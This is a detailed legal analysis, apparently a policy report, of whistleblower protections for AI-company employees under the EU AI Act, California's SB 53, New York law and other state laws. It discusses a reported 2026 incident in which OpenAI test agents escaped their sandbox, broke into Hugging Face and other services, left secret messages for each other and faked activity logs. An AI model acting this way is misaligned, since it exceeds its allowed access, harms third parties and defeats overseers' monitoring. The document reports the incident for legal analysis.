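Employees should keep a dated note of what they saw, what they inferred from it and which duty they thought the company had broken, because it may later be the best evidence that their belief was reasonable. Getting a lawyer's advice before reporting also helps show this.

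### The duties that a model developer can breach

Article 53 of the AI Act applies to all providers of general-purpose models, with some exceptions for open-source ones. Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), those risks include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 operations is a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws, so any model that makes a company a frontier developer in California presumably also counts as a systemic-risk model in the EU once the AI Act applies to it.

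| Duty | Example of a breach that an insider might see |
|---|---|
| **Article 53: all general-purpose models** | |
| Keep technical documentation, including test results, and give it to the AI Office on request | A manager removes failed tests from the file before sending it |
| Tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do | The sales team hides a known fault from a firm that makes medical software |
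| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | The company's web crawler ignores publishers' legally valid opt-outs |
| Publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content | The summary leaves out a large collection of pirated books |
| **Article 55: models with systemic risk** | |
| Evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses | The company releases a model without doing any adversarial testing |
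| Assess and mitigate systemic risks | Tests show that the model gives expert help with a biological weapon, and the company releases it with no added safeguards |
| Track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office | The company learns that its model helped to shut down a power grid and tells nobody |
| Protect the model and its infrastructure against intruders | Hundreds of people can copy the model's weights, and the company keeps no record of who does |

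A report about poor risk mitigation needs more detail than one about a missing summary or an unreported incident. Whether a company has done enough to mitigate a risk is a matter of judgement rather than simple fact, so the employee has to explain more to show that their belief was reasonable.

Breaking a voluntary commitment does not automatically breach the AI Act. The Act lets developers rely on an official code of practice to show that they comply with their duties, but a developer that departs from the code may still comply in some other way. The departure is therefore only evidence of a breach. California, by contrast, makes a large developer's own published safety framework binding.

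### Dangers that break no rule

The Directive protects reports of breaches, not reports of danger as such. The AI Office's invitation to whistleblowers may mislead workers about this. When the AI Office opened its whistleblower channel, AIWI quoted it as welcoming information on possible violations or "any other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust". A worker who responded by reporting a danger that involves no breach could find that the Directive does not protect them from dismissal. The European Commission's current page invites reports of "harmful practices or other violations", which is closer to the legal test but not identical.

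Article 55 narrows this gap because it requires developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks. Many serious dangers from a released model, such as the biological weapon example in the table, will therefore also be breaches, or at least look enough like breaches to satisfy the belief test.

The main dangers left outside are these:

- risks from a model that is too small to count as systemic;
- risks that the company assessed properly and decided to accept, on a judgement that the employee thinks is wrong;
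- the general pace of development, which was one of the concerns behind the 2024 open letter;
- risks from models that the company has not released, if the exemption for research and testing applies.

National law may fill part of the gap. French law protects employees who report a threat to the public interest, and Irish law protects those who report danger to health or safety. The item that Germany added covers only breaches of the AI Act, so an employee there would need to identify one. For this kind of concern, protection can differ as much between EU countries as between California and New York.

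### Would a report about the Hugging Face incident have concerned a breach?

OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face on 21 July 2026. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company’s Systems by Mistake* (2026) reported that the models under test included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and that they were running with reduced guardrails. A week later, Fortune (2026) reported that the models had broken into four accounts across four services. Modal Labs was one of the companies affected.

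Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead on AI, said of this, "We learned of it from a corporate blog", in comments that The Next Web published. European officials did not learn of it from a regulator's inspection or an insider.

An employee might have wanted to report the incident as a failure to mitigate the risks of cyberattack and loss of control, both of which the Commission lists as systemic risks. But Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that, under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before the company places it on the market. This exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions". If the exemption covered OpenAI's activity, there was no AI Act breach to report.

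#### The case that the exemption applies

OpenAI was running an evaluation, which is the kind of activity the exemption describes, and at least one of the models was unreleased. The AI Act defines placing a model on the market as first supplying it for distribution or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity. A company that tests a model on its own computers has not supplied it to anyone.

The exception for real-world testing may not help the employee either. The Act defines this as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data. OpenAI meant to keep its models inside a test environment, so an accident that takes a model outside it does not obviously qualify.

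The exemption also has a policy reason. Developers need to find out what a model can do before they release it, and a law that treated each dangerous test result as a violation might discourage them from testing.

#### The case that the Act applies

By the time the models were inside other companies' systems, they were plainly operating in real-world conditions. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, told MLex (2026) that the Act cannot create "a regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent leaves its controlled environment. His argument is strong as a view of what the law should do, but it fits less well with the Act's definition of real-world testing.

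The Commission has suggested a different route. It told MLex that a company's internal use of a model, including testing of this kind, might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. The Act's recitals give this some support, because they exclude purely internal uses only if those uses are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Testing is arguably essential to selling a model, and an intrusion into a site that hosts other people's data may well affect their rights. But recitals cannot override the definition in the Act itself, and a test in a sealed environment is hard to describe as supply to the EU market.

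A simpler argument is that the exemption for testing before release had ended for GPT-5.6 Sol if OpenAI had placed it on the EU market by then. Claims Journal describes only the other model as unreleased, which implies that GPT-5.6 Sol was already available. OpenAI could answer that it was testing a version with weaker guardrails, which it had never offered to customers. It is unclear whether that version counts as a separate model under the Act.

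Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green MEP who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that assessing incidents one at a time "is not enough for legal certainty". He wants the Commission to explain how it reads the exemption, and thinks the Act would need updating if the exemption is as broad as some suggest. The question remained open at the end of the year. In October, *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the AI Office was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had been involved in similar incidents, and that lawyers disputed the Act's reach. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies on 6 December and that formal investigations could open that month.

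#### What this means for an employee

An employee does not have to wait until it is settled whether the Act applies, because the test in Article 6 is whether they had reasonable grounds to believe that it did. The Commission has said that the Act might cover internal testing, and is considering formal action on that basis. An EU-based employee who reported a similar incident now would have a good argument that their belief was reasonable, even if a court later ruled that the incident fell under the exemption. The argument would be much weaker for employees who reported after such a ruling, since they could no longer reasonably rely on the Commission's view.

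The Directive did not yet protect reports of AI Act breaches when OpenAI made its disclosure in July, so an employee who went to the AI Office that week would have needed to report a breach of another law to be protected. Data protection law is the most likely candidate if the models reached personal data, because Article 2(8) of the AI Act requires research exempt from the Act to comply with other EU law. Hacking is also illegal in most countries, but the crime usually requires intent, and it would be hard to show that anyone at OpenAI intended the intrusion.

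Someone who warned beforehand that the test environment was insecure would have had the weakest claim to protection. They would have needed reasonable grounds to believe both that the Act covered the test and that a breach was very likely. Few people could have cited a comparable escape before July, but an engineer who finds the same kind of flaw today can cite several.

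## Which dangers and violations can be reported in California

Section 1107.1(a) of the Labor Code, which SB 53 added, protects covered employees who report a violation of SB 53's rules for developers or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. Other employees can also report a violation under section 1102.5, but they have no protection for reporting such a danger. A violation is usually easier to show because the employee does not have to estimate how many deaths a model might cause.

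### What makes a risk catastrophic

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the enacted text of the law, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a model will materially contribute to harm. The harm has to meet three conditions:

1. It kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes property damage or losses of over $1 billion.
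2. It arises from a single incident.
3. In that incident, the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or evades the control of its developer or user, or acts criminally with no meaningful human oversight. Criminal acts here means a cyberattack, or anything that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

The first condition appears to count deaths and serious injuries together, so an incident that killed 30 people and seriously injured 25 would be large enough. An employee cannot combine harm to people with harm to property, so a danger of 40 deaths and $800 million in damage meets neither threshold.

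A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count towards the $1 billion in property loss. The San Francisco Public Press, in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025), misread this rule as a limit on what a whistleblower could sue to recover. The whistleblower chapter mentions property loss only when it defines catastrophic risks and critical safety incidents.

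The thresholds measure how bad the harm would be. SB 53 sets no minimum probability, requiring only that the risk be "foreseeable and material". A 2% chance that a model helps someone kill 1,000 people might therefore count, while the near-certain death of 40 people does not. It is unclear how small a chance a court would still consider material.

The list in the third condition leaves out many ways of causing harm. If a model gave a hospital network wrong medical advice and hundreds of patients died, the harm would be large enough, but the list does not include bad advice.

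A catastrophic risk must also endanger "public health or safety" before an employee can report it on this basis. Suppose a model could steal $2 billion from a bank without human involvement. That meets the definition of a catastrophic risk, but the company could argue that nobody's health or safety is in danger. The employee could reply that the legislature would not have included a property threshold if property losses never counted. The employee would have a stronger case if the model could attack a power grid.

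The danger also has to be "specific", which probably rules out a general worry that the company is moving too fast. An employee should be able to point to something like a test result or a missing safeguard.

The definition is broad. It covers the "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, so it includes models that a company has not released. Lawyers dispute how far the EU's AI Act covers such models. For whistleblowers, the California definition also includes any general-purpose model that a frontier developer works on, even one trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. But the danger must come from the employer's own activities, so a researcher who learns that a rival company has a dangerous model cannot use this provision.

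### What the definition excludes

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from information that anyone could find in a substantially similar form outside a general-purpose AI model. A chatbot that repeats a passage from a chemistry textbook therefore does not create a catastrophic risk under the law. The exclusion probably does not apply if the chatbot works out why a would-be attacker's procedure keeps failing and corrects it, because no textbook contains that help. The exclusion also does not apply merely because a competitor's chatbot gives the same answer.

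Another exclusion covers harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to it.

The most contentious exclusion is for risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) objects that lawful federal activity can be deadly, citing the atomic bomb tests in Nevada. The San Francisco Public Press notes that the Department of Defense announced partnerships with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025, while the legislature was considering the bill.

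An employee who thinks the military's lawful use of a model is too dangerous therefore cannot rely on the catastrophic-risk provision. One who finds that the company hid failed safety tests from the military has a better case, because that risk comes at least partly from the company's own conduct. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body.

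### Reasonable cause to believe

An employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the information discloses a danger or violation that SB 53 covers. The phrase comes from section 1102.5, and courts applying that section have protected employees who reasonably suspected illegal activity even when no violation had occurred. The Institute for Law & AI considers the standard favourable to whistleblowers, though it is stricter than the good-faith test for using a large developer's anonymous internal channel.

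SB 53 does not require an employee to prove that a risk would cause the required damage. An engineer who reasonably estimates that an attack would kill 60 people keeps protection even if experts later put the figure at 20. Some critics overstate what an employee must establish. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, for example, told the San Francisco Public Press that a whistleblower would need a "crystal ball" and would have to be able to prove that the damage would occur.

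Rosenberg does identify a real difficulty, though, because the employee's belief has to cover every part of the definition: the scale of the harm, the single incident and the way the model causes it. Someone who believes an attack would kill 40 people, and wrongly thinks 40 is enough, probably has no protection, because the facts as they believe them would not amount to a catastrophic risk.

A dated note is as useful in California as in the EU. It should record which test the model passed, what kind of target the result applies to, and how many people depend on that target.

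### Violations of SB 53

Employees can report a violation regardless of how much harm it involves. Which violations they can report depends on the duties that apply to their company, and several of the most useful duties apply only to large frontier developers.

| Duty | Who must comply |
|---|---|
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its frontier models, or about how it manages that risk | All frontier developers |
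| Report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days | All frontier developers |
| If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours | All frontier developers |
| Publish a basic transparency report when releasing a new or substantially modified frontier model, covering matters such as its intended uses | All frontier developers |
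| Publish a safety framework, comply with it and review it every year | Large frontier developers |
| Publish any material change to the framework, with a justification, within 30 days | Large frontier developers |
| Include summaries of catastrophic risk assessments and their results in the transparency report | Large frontier developers |
| Send the state regular summaries of assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of models, by default every three months | Large frontier developers |
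| Make no materially false or misleading statement about compliance with the framework | Large frontier developers |

SB 53 sets civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but only for large frontier developers. An employee of a smaller frontier developer is still protected when reporting a false statement about catastrophic risk, even though the state cannot fine the company for it under SB 53.

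The duty to comply with the framework may be the most useful to employees. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, secures unreleased model weights and manages the risk of models circumventing oversight during internal use. If a company commits in its framework to an outside evaluation before a model goes into wide internal use and then skips it, any employee can report that without having to show that the model is dangerous.

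The weakness is that companies write their own frameworks, and a vague promise to "consider appropriate testing" is very hard to break. According to Singer and colleagues in *Trust but Verify*, one of the choices California has to make in implementing the law is how detailed frameworks should be. That choice will affect how much employees can report.

A false statement is a violation only if the error is material, so an invented test would count but a wrong date for a real one probably would not. SB 53 also exempts statements that the company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. Evidence that managers knew about the error, such as an email circulating the true results before publication, would therefore help an employee's report. The good-faith exemption does not apply when a large developer fails to follow its own framework.

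*Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, Reuters, 2026) explains that no broad US rule requires developers to publicly disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. Under SB 53, withholding an alarming test result is a violation only if it breaches a specific duty, for example when a large developer omits the result from a transparency report that should summarise it.

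SB 53 covers information that a developer "has violated" the act, while the EU's Whistleblower Directive also covers breaches that are very likely to occur. Under SB 53, an employee who learns on Wednesday that the company will release a model on Friday without the required report may have no violation to disclose until Friday. Section 1102.5 helps a little because it also protects employees who refuse to take part in an activity that would break the law.

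### When a company must report a critical safety incident

An employee can report a company for keeping quiet about a critical safety incident, and in doing so can describe the incident itself. For the company's reporting duty, the term covers four events:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
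- a developer loses control of a frontier model and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the last of these can happen before anyone is harmed, and it excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".

The employee also needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has not filed a report. This can be hard to find out because California exempts these reports from its public records law, but the employee can ask the team responsible. The Institute for Law & AI notes that companies have a reason to tell staff when they have filed, since this avoids unnecessary reports to the Attorney General.

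### Five examples

The table applies both tests to five situations at a large frontier developer. In the first three, the model would act without human oversight. In the first four, the company has so far complied with SB 53.

| What the employee learns | Which subject applies | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A model could attack a hospital's systems and kill 40 people | Neither | The attack would also seriously injure at least 11 others |
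| A model could cause 200 deaths, ten in each of 20 unrelated incidents | Neither | A single escape by the model would lead to all 20 |
| A model could cause $800 million in damage to a port | Neither | The same incident would also kill or seriously injure more than 50 people |
| Criminals could use a model in a cyberattack that kills 500 people, choosing the target and approving each step | Neither | The criminals would set a goal and leave the model to pursue it |
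| The safety framework states that outside experts test every model for help with biological weapons, but no such testing takes place | Violation | The company had already removed the promise from its framework and published the change with a justification |

Whether the 200 deaths qualify depends on the meaning of "single incident", which SB 53 does not define. The Institute for Law & AI warns that deaths through separate channels and at different times might not qualify. But the definition refers to harm "arising from a single incident involving" a model that, for example, evades control. If a model escaped once and then disrupted 20 hospitals over a month, an employee could reasonably argue that the escape was the incident and that all the deaths arose from it.

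The cyberattack example is the most troubling because the law leaves out a danger far above the threshold. The Institute reads the law as excluding any cyberattack that a human directs, however large. The exclusion is worded slightly more narrowly and applies only to attacks with "meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". Someone who types a single instruction and then leaves the attack to run has directed it but arguably has not supervised it.

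Real attacks fall between these extremes. In CalMatters' transcript of a hearing on 10 August, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), Kyla Guru, a cyber threats policy manager at Anthropic, described a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used the company's model against 30 organisations, with AI doing about 80 to 90% of the work. The remaining 10 to 20% would probably amount to meaningful oversight if people chose the targets and approved the theft of data, but probably not if they only restarted a crashed program.

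Any of the first four dangers could still lead to a reportable violation. For instance, the company might release the model without fixing the weakness, even though its framework requires the fix before release. A misleading public statement is less likely to be reportable. SB 53 bans false statements about catastrophic risk, so a company that denied a danger to 40 people might not have broken that rule.

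Section 1102.5 also covers violations of other laws. For example, if the company deceived customers by concealing the danger to the port, an employee could report a breach of consumer protection law.

### The Hugging Face incident

According to the state, OpenAI did not have to report its models' break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told legislators at the August hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. His assessment is clearly right for three of the four kinds of critical safety incident. OpenAI did lose control of its models, but nobody is known to have died or been injured, and the damage was far from catastrophic.

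It is much less clear whether the AI agents' behavior fits the fourth kind, deception. Mission Local reports that, according to the AI research nonprofit METR, the agents left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking logs looks like an attempt to subvert monitoring.

The exclusion for evaluations in California's AI law covers only deception, and only when the developer designed the evaluation to elicit it. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* is therefore too broad in stating that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI says the evaluation measured how good the models were at hacking, so the exclusion should not apply unless the evaluation was also meant to find out whether they would deceive OpenAI.

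The remaining issue is whether the deception showed a "materially increased catastrophic risk". About 700 agents took part in the attack without a human directing them, and they got into another company's systems, which suggests they could have attacked something more important. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports Hugging Face's finding that the agents accessed five customer datasets. However, they were trying to steal the answers to a test, and OpenAI had deliberately switched off the filters that normally prevent cyberattacks.

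Snow gave the state's view before METR published its findings in late August. The agency has not publicly changed its position since, and told Mission Local that the law does not require AI companies to report all their cybersecurity incidents. A court might well agree. But the law requires only that an employee's belief be reasonable, and an OpenAI employee who knew about the faked logs and reported the company for not notifying the state would have had a good argument that their belief met that standard.

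#### Warning of the danger beforehand

A covered employee who warned in June that the test environment was insecure would not have needed to identify a violation. An escape followed by an unsupervised cyberattack fits the list of causes almost exactly. The difficulty would have been the scale of the harm, because the employee would have needed some reason to think that the agents could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Test results showing that the agents could break into hospital or power systems would have been such a reason, but evidence that they could break into a website that hosts AI models would not have been enough.

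#### Reporting misleading statements

Employees could also have reported what OpenAI told the public. On 16 November, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued the company. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran these tests under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. According to Xinhua, the complaint also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 loss-of-control incidents to investigators but had disclosed only 27 publicly.

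OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has ruled on the allegations.

If the allegations are true, the assurances could violate SB 53's ban on misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk. The complaint's caption instead cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The choice of law matters little for an employee, because section 1102.5 protects reports to the government about violations of any state statute. An engineer who knew that the assurances were false could have reported them under that section as a violation of the Unfair Competition Law, even if the tests involved no catastrophic risk.

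The reporting duty may change. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that OpenAI wants the state to strengthen SB 53. If the legislature required developers to report escapes that injure nobody, failing to report one would become a violation, which would also widen whistleblower protection.

### Whether the threshold deters reports

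The Institute for Law & AI worries that the catastrophic-risk test will discourage employees from reporting dangers. The dangers of AI are new and uncertain, so an employee can rarely calculate how many people a failure would harm, and someone who guesses wrong may lose their job. The Institute also calls the threshold of more than 50 people unprecedented. Luskin expects companies to exploit the vague terms in court and notes that the Dodd-Frank Act, a federal law on financial wrongdoing, has no monetary threshold for protection against retaliation.

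Senator Scott Wiener defends SB 53 as a bold step because it protects reports about safety practices that may not break any law. This is a gain for California's AI workers, but workers in some other industries already had similar protection. The San Francisco Public Press found that federal aviation, motor vehicle and railway laws protect reports of safety hazards whether or not they are violations, and that California's health care law does the same for reports of unsafe patient care.

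The best argument for a narrow test is that it produces better-informed reports. The Institute makes this argument for limiting who can report, but it can be extended to limiting what they report. An employee who has to connect a test result to a particular kind of attack, and then to a number of victims, will probably give the Attorney General more useful information than a general warning would. This matters because, as the Institute points out, state agencies still need access to specialist expertise to evaluate such reports. If agencies receive many vague warnings, they could overlook a serious one.

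However, the threshold depends on the size of a danger, not the quality of the evidence for it. A careful report about a flaw that would kill 40 people fails the test, while a more speculative one about thousands of deaths may pass. This gives employees a reason to exaggerate. The requirements of reasonable cause and a "specific and substantial" danger already screen out poorly supported reports, and would still do so if the legislature lowered the threshold.

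There is little evidence yet of how many employees the threshold has deterred. From 1 January 2027 the Attorney General must publish an annual anonymised summary of covered employees' reports. A low number of reports could mean either that employees saw few serious dangers or that they were afraid to report them.

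## What New York protects, and how Illinois, Connecticut and Congress differ

New York's section 740 protects employees who report dangers far below California's threshold, even if the company has broken no rule. The first version of the RAISE Act also had whistleblower protections, but legislators removed them days before the final vote. Illinois and Connecticut have followed California's model. A federal bill would cover some concerns that none of these states' laws mentions, but it was still in committee as of June 2026.

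### How the RAISE Act lost its employee protections

Assemblymember Alex Bores introduced the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) on 5 March 2025. Section 1422 of the original text, on the "protections, rights and obligations of employees", barred a large developer from retaliating against an employee who told the company or the state's Attorney General about "an unreasonable or substantial risk of critical harm". The employee needed reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities posed the risk.

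Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model doing something that would be a serious crime if a human did it. The protection applied "regardless of the employer's compliance with applicable law", so an employee would not have needed to identify a violation.

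The section also covered corporate officers, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the risk of critical harm, all of whom California's SB 53 leaves out. A company would have owed a penalty of up to $10,000 to each employee it retaliated against.

The protections disappeared between the amended texts of 3 June and 9 June 2025, both listed in Open States' *S 6953*, a record of the Senate version. The 3 June text, published by the New York State Senate, kept the section that contained them and added a deadline for telling employees about their rights. The 9 June text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), omits that section and reuses its number for a section on violations. Both houses passed the 9 June version on 12 June.

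Bores's reason, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), was that his office believed "most (if not all)" of the conduct in the section was "already covered in the New York Labor Law".

Governor Kathy Hochul therefore did not remove the protections, although she later had much of the bill rewritten. According to MultiState, she reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's SB 53, then compromised with Bores. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) also describes SB 53 as her model. But the rewrite left out California's whistleblower rules, so New York passed up a second chance to include such protections.

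The final text, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), has ten sections, and none forbids retaliation. Summaries that describe the RAISE Act as forbidding it are wrong. The mistake is easy to make because accounts of the early bill are still online. For example, Whistleblower Network News' *New York’s Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* (2025) correctly described the bill as it stood in May 2025, a month before the protections were removed.

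### Whether the general law covers the same ground

Bores was largely right about a developer's own employees, because most of the catastrophes the deleted section described would also count as dangers to public health or safety under section 740.

He was less right about people outside the company. The deleted section barred a developer's contractors from retaliating against their own staff for reports about the developer's activities. If an outside testing firm had fired an employee for warning the Attorney General about a client's model, the employee would have had a claim. Section 740 probably gives that employee no claim, because it covers only the employer's own activities. Unpaid advisers also lost protection, because section 740 covers only people who work for pay.

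The deleted section also covered some purely financial dangers, such as a model that could cause $1 billion in losses without threatening anyone's health or safety. Section 740 protects an employee who reports such a model only if the employee points to a violation of law.

The New York State Senate's final text of the RAISE Act leaves section 740 intact. Section 1424 of the act provides that its duties do not limit "any rights or remedies under existing law". Under another provision, the act creates no private right of action, so individuals cannot sue a developer for breaking it. An employer might cite this provision against a dismissed whistleblower, but the argument is weak because the whistleblower would be suing under section 740 over the dismissal, not over the developer's breach of the RAISE Act.

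### What counts as a danger under section 740

Until January 2022, section 740 would have given AI workers little protection. Vote Smart's *Governor Hochul Signs Legislation Protecting Employees From Retaliation* explains that employees had to show an actual violation of law that created a substantial and specific danger. In *Bordell v. General Electric* (1996), New York's highest court rejected the claim of a worker who had reported suspected radiation exposure at a nuclear laboratory. He reasonably believed the company had broken a rule, but the court required an actual violation.

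The amended section no longer requires both a violation and a danger, and an employee needs only a reasonable belief in either one. The law firm Debevoise (2021) describes the new section as covering violations of any federal, state or local statute, rule or regulation, "regardless of subject matter".

The section does not define "substantial and specific danger". The leading decisions predate the amendment and do not concern AI, but they give some guidance:

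- In *Remba v. Federation Employment and Guidance Service* (1990), New York's highest court held that fraudulent billing was not a danger to public health or safety. Financial harm alone is therefore unlikely to qualify.
- In *Webb-Weber v. Community Action for Human Services* (2014), the same court held that an employee's complaint did not have to name the law that the employer had broken. It did have to identify the particular activities, policies or practices at issue.
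- In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), a federal appeals court interpreted the same phrase in the law that protects federal government employees. It looked at how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be.

*Chambers* does not bind New York's courts, but its approach suits AI risks better than requiring a fixed number of victims. A near-certain danger to 40 people could qualify because it is likely, and a small chance of killing thousands could qualify because it is serious. The third factor, timing, may weaken warnings about future models. A warning about a model that the company will release next week is much stronger than one about a system it might build in three years.

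An employee should therefore describe what the company is doing, who could be hurt and how. "Our safety culture is poor" would probably fail, but "We are releasing a model that got into a simulated hospital network in eight of ten tests, and we have not fixed it" should pass.

### How the two states' danger tests compare

The table assumes that the company has broken no rule and that the employee has good evidence. The California column also assumes a covered employee.

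| Danger | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| A model could attack a hospital's systems and kill 40 people | No, too few victims | Yes |
| A model's wrong medical advice could kill hundreds of patients | No, because bad advice is not a listed cause | Yes |
| Criminals could direct a model in a cyberattack that kills 500 people | No, because humans would be overseeing the attack | Probably, if the company is supplying the model without adequate safeguards |
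| The military's lawful use of a model could kill civilians | No, because SB 53 excludes lawful federal activity | Arguable, since section 740 has no such exclusion but the danger must come from the employer's own activity |
| A model could steal $2 billion from a bank without human involvement | Arguable | Probably not |
| The company is developing AI too quickly in general | No | No |

New York protects employees more than California does in the first three cases, which are the ones they are most likely to face. California may protect them more in the bank case, but only if a court there counts a purely financial loss as a danger to public health or safety.

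An employee in New York who had warned in June 2026 that OpenAI's test environment was insecure would also have found it easier to qualify for protection than a colleague in San Francisco. They would not have needed to show that escaped agents could harm more than 50 people, but they would still have had to explain how a break-in could threaten someone's health or safety.

### Violations that the RAISE Act adds

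From 1 January 2027 the RAISE Act gives New York employees more violations to report. Most match those in California, such as a large developer's failure to follow its published safety framework. The differences in the New York State Senate's final text are these:

- A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. If a company waits ten days, an employee can report a violation in New York but not yet in California.
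- A large developer must file a disclosure statement that identifies its owners and offices, and pay a share of the cost of the new state office that oversees the act. False information in the statement is a violation.
- The new office, part of the Department of Financial Services, can make rules.

Of these, the department's power to make rules could matter most. Section 740 covers violations of rules as well as statutes, so each new rule would widen what employees can report, with no vote needed in the legislature. The act specifically allows the department to consider requiring more information after an incident. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that California's law gives its agency no comparable power.

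Section 740 may not protect some reports until the RAISE Act's duty starts in January 2027. Suppose an engineer in Manhattan learns in December 2026 that a company has ignored its safety framework. This already violates California's SB 53, but Section 740 covers "state" statutes without specifying whether another state's count. The engineer would be safer reporting any resulting danger or waiting until January.

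A breach of the EU's AI Act is an even harder case, because section 740's definition refers to federal, state and local law. An employee in New York who tells a manager that the company skipped an evaluation required in Europe should also point out any danger to the public, or any American law the company may have broken.

#### What the governor's rewrite removed

The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have given employees much more to report, because it banned large developers from releasing a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The rewrite dropped the ban, so an employee who objects to such a release must now rely on the danger test or find another violation.

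The June version also required companies to report a wider range of incidents, including a "critical failure of any technical or administrative controls" and a model acting on its own without a user's request. An incident had to provide demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 would arguably have qualified, and the act would have been in force by then under its original start date. An OpenAI employee in New York could have reported the company if it had missed the 72-hour deadline. The final act uses California's narrower definition, which the California authorities think the incident did not meet.

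### What New York still lacks

New York does not require AI companies to provide an anonymous internal channel for safety reports. The RAISE Act requires each developer's transparency report to include a way to contact the company, but the contact method need not be anonymous and nobody has to investigate the messages received. Many large developers will have built an anonymous internal channel for their Californian staff and may open it to all employees, but a company that excluded its New York staff would not break New York law.

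The RAISE Act also requires the new state office to accept reports of critical safety incidents from members of the public, which would include employees. However, the office "shall" review developers' reports but only "may" review those from the public, so an employee whose report contradicts the company's account has no guarantee that the office will review it.

California must publish figures on whistleblowing from 2027. New York's annual report, which starts in 2028, will cover incidents but not whistleblowing, so outsiders may not find out if employees there rarely use their broader rights.

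Employees can learn about section 740 at work, because it requires every employer to post a notice about it. The New York State Department of Labor's *Notice of Employee Rights, Protections, and Obligations Under Labor Law Section 740* reprints the section. The notice does not mention AI, so an engineer who finds no protection in the state's AI law may not realise that the notice describes relevant protections.

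### Illinois and Connecticut

Illinois's SB 315, now Public Act 0538, and Connecticut's SB 5 follow California's design. Illinois requires an anonymous internal channel, as California's SB 53 already does.

The more important difference between the states is in their general whistleblower laws. Since January 2025, the Illinois Whistleblower Act has protected employees who believe in good faith that their employer's activity violates the law or poses a substantial and specific danger to employees or to public health or safety. An engineer in Chicago who reports a danger to 40 people can therefore rely on a law much like New York's. The new AI act adds a reporting channel and rules written for frontier developers, but an employee with a concern below the catastrophic level will probably be better protected under the older act.

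Connecticut's main whistleblower statute is closer to California's section 1102.5. It protects employees who report a violation or suspected violation of law to a public body, but not those who report a danger that involves no such violation. SB 5 therefore adds more to Connecticut law than Illinois's act adds to Illinois law.

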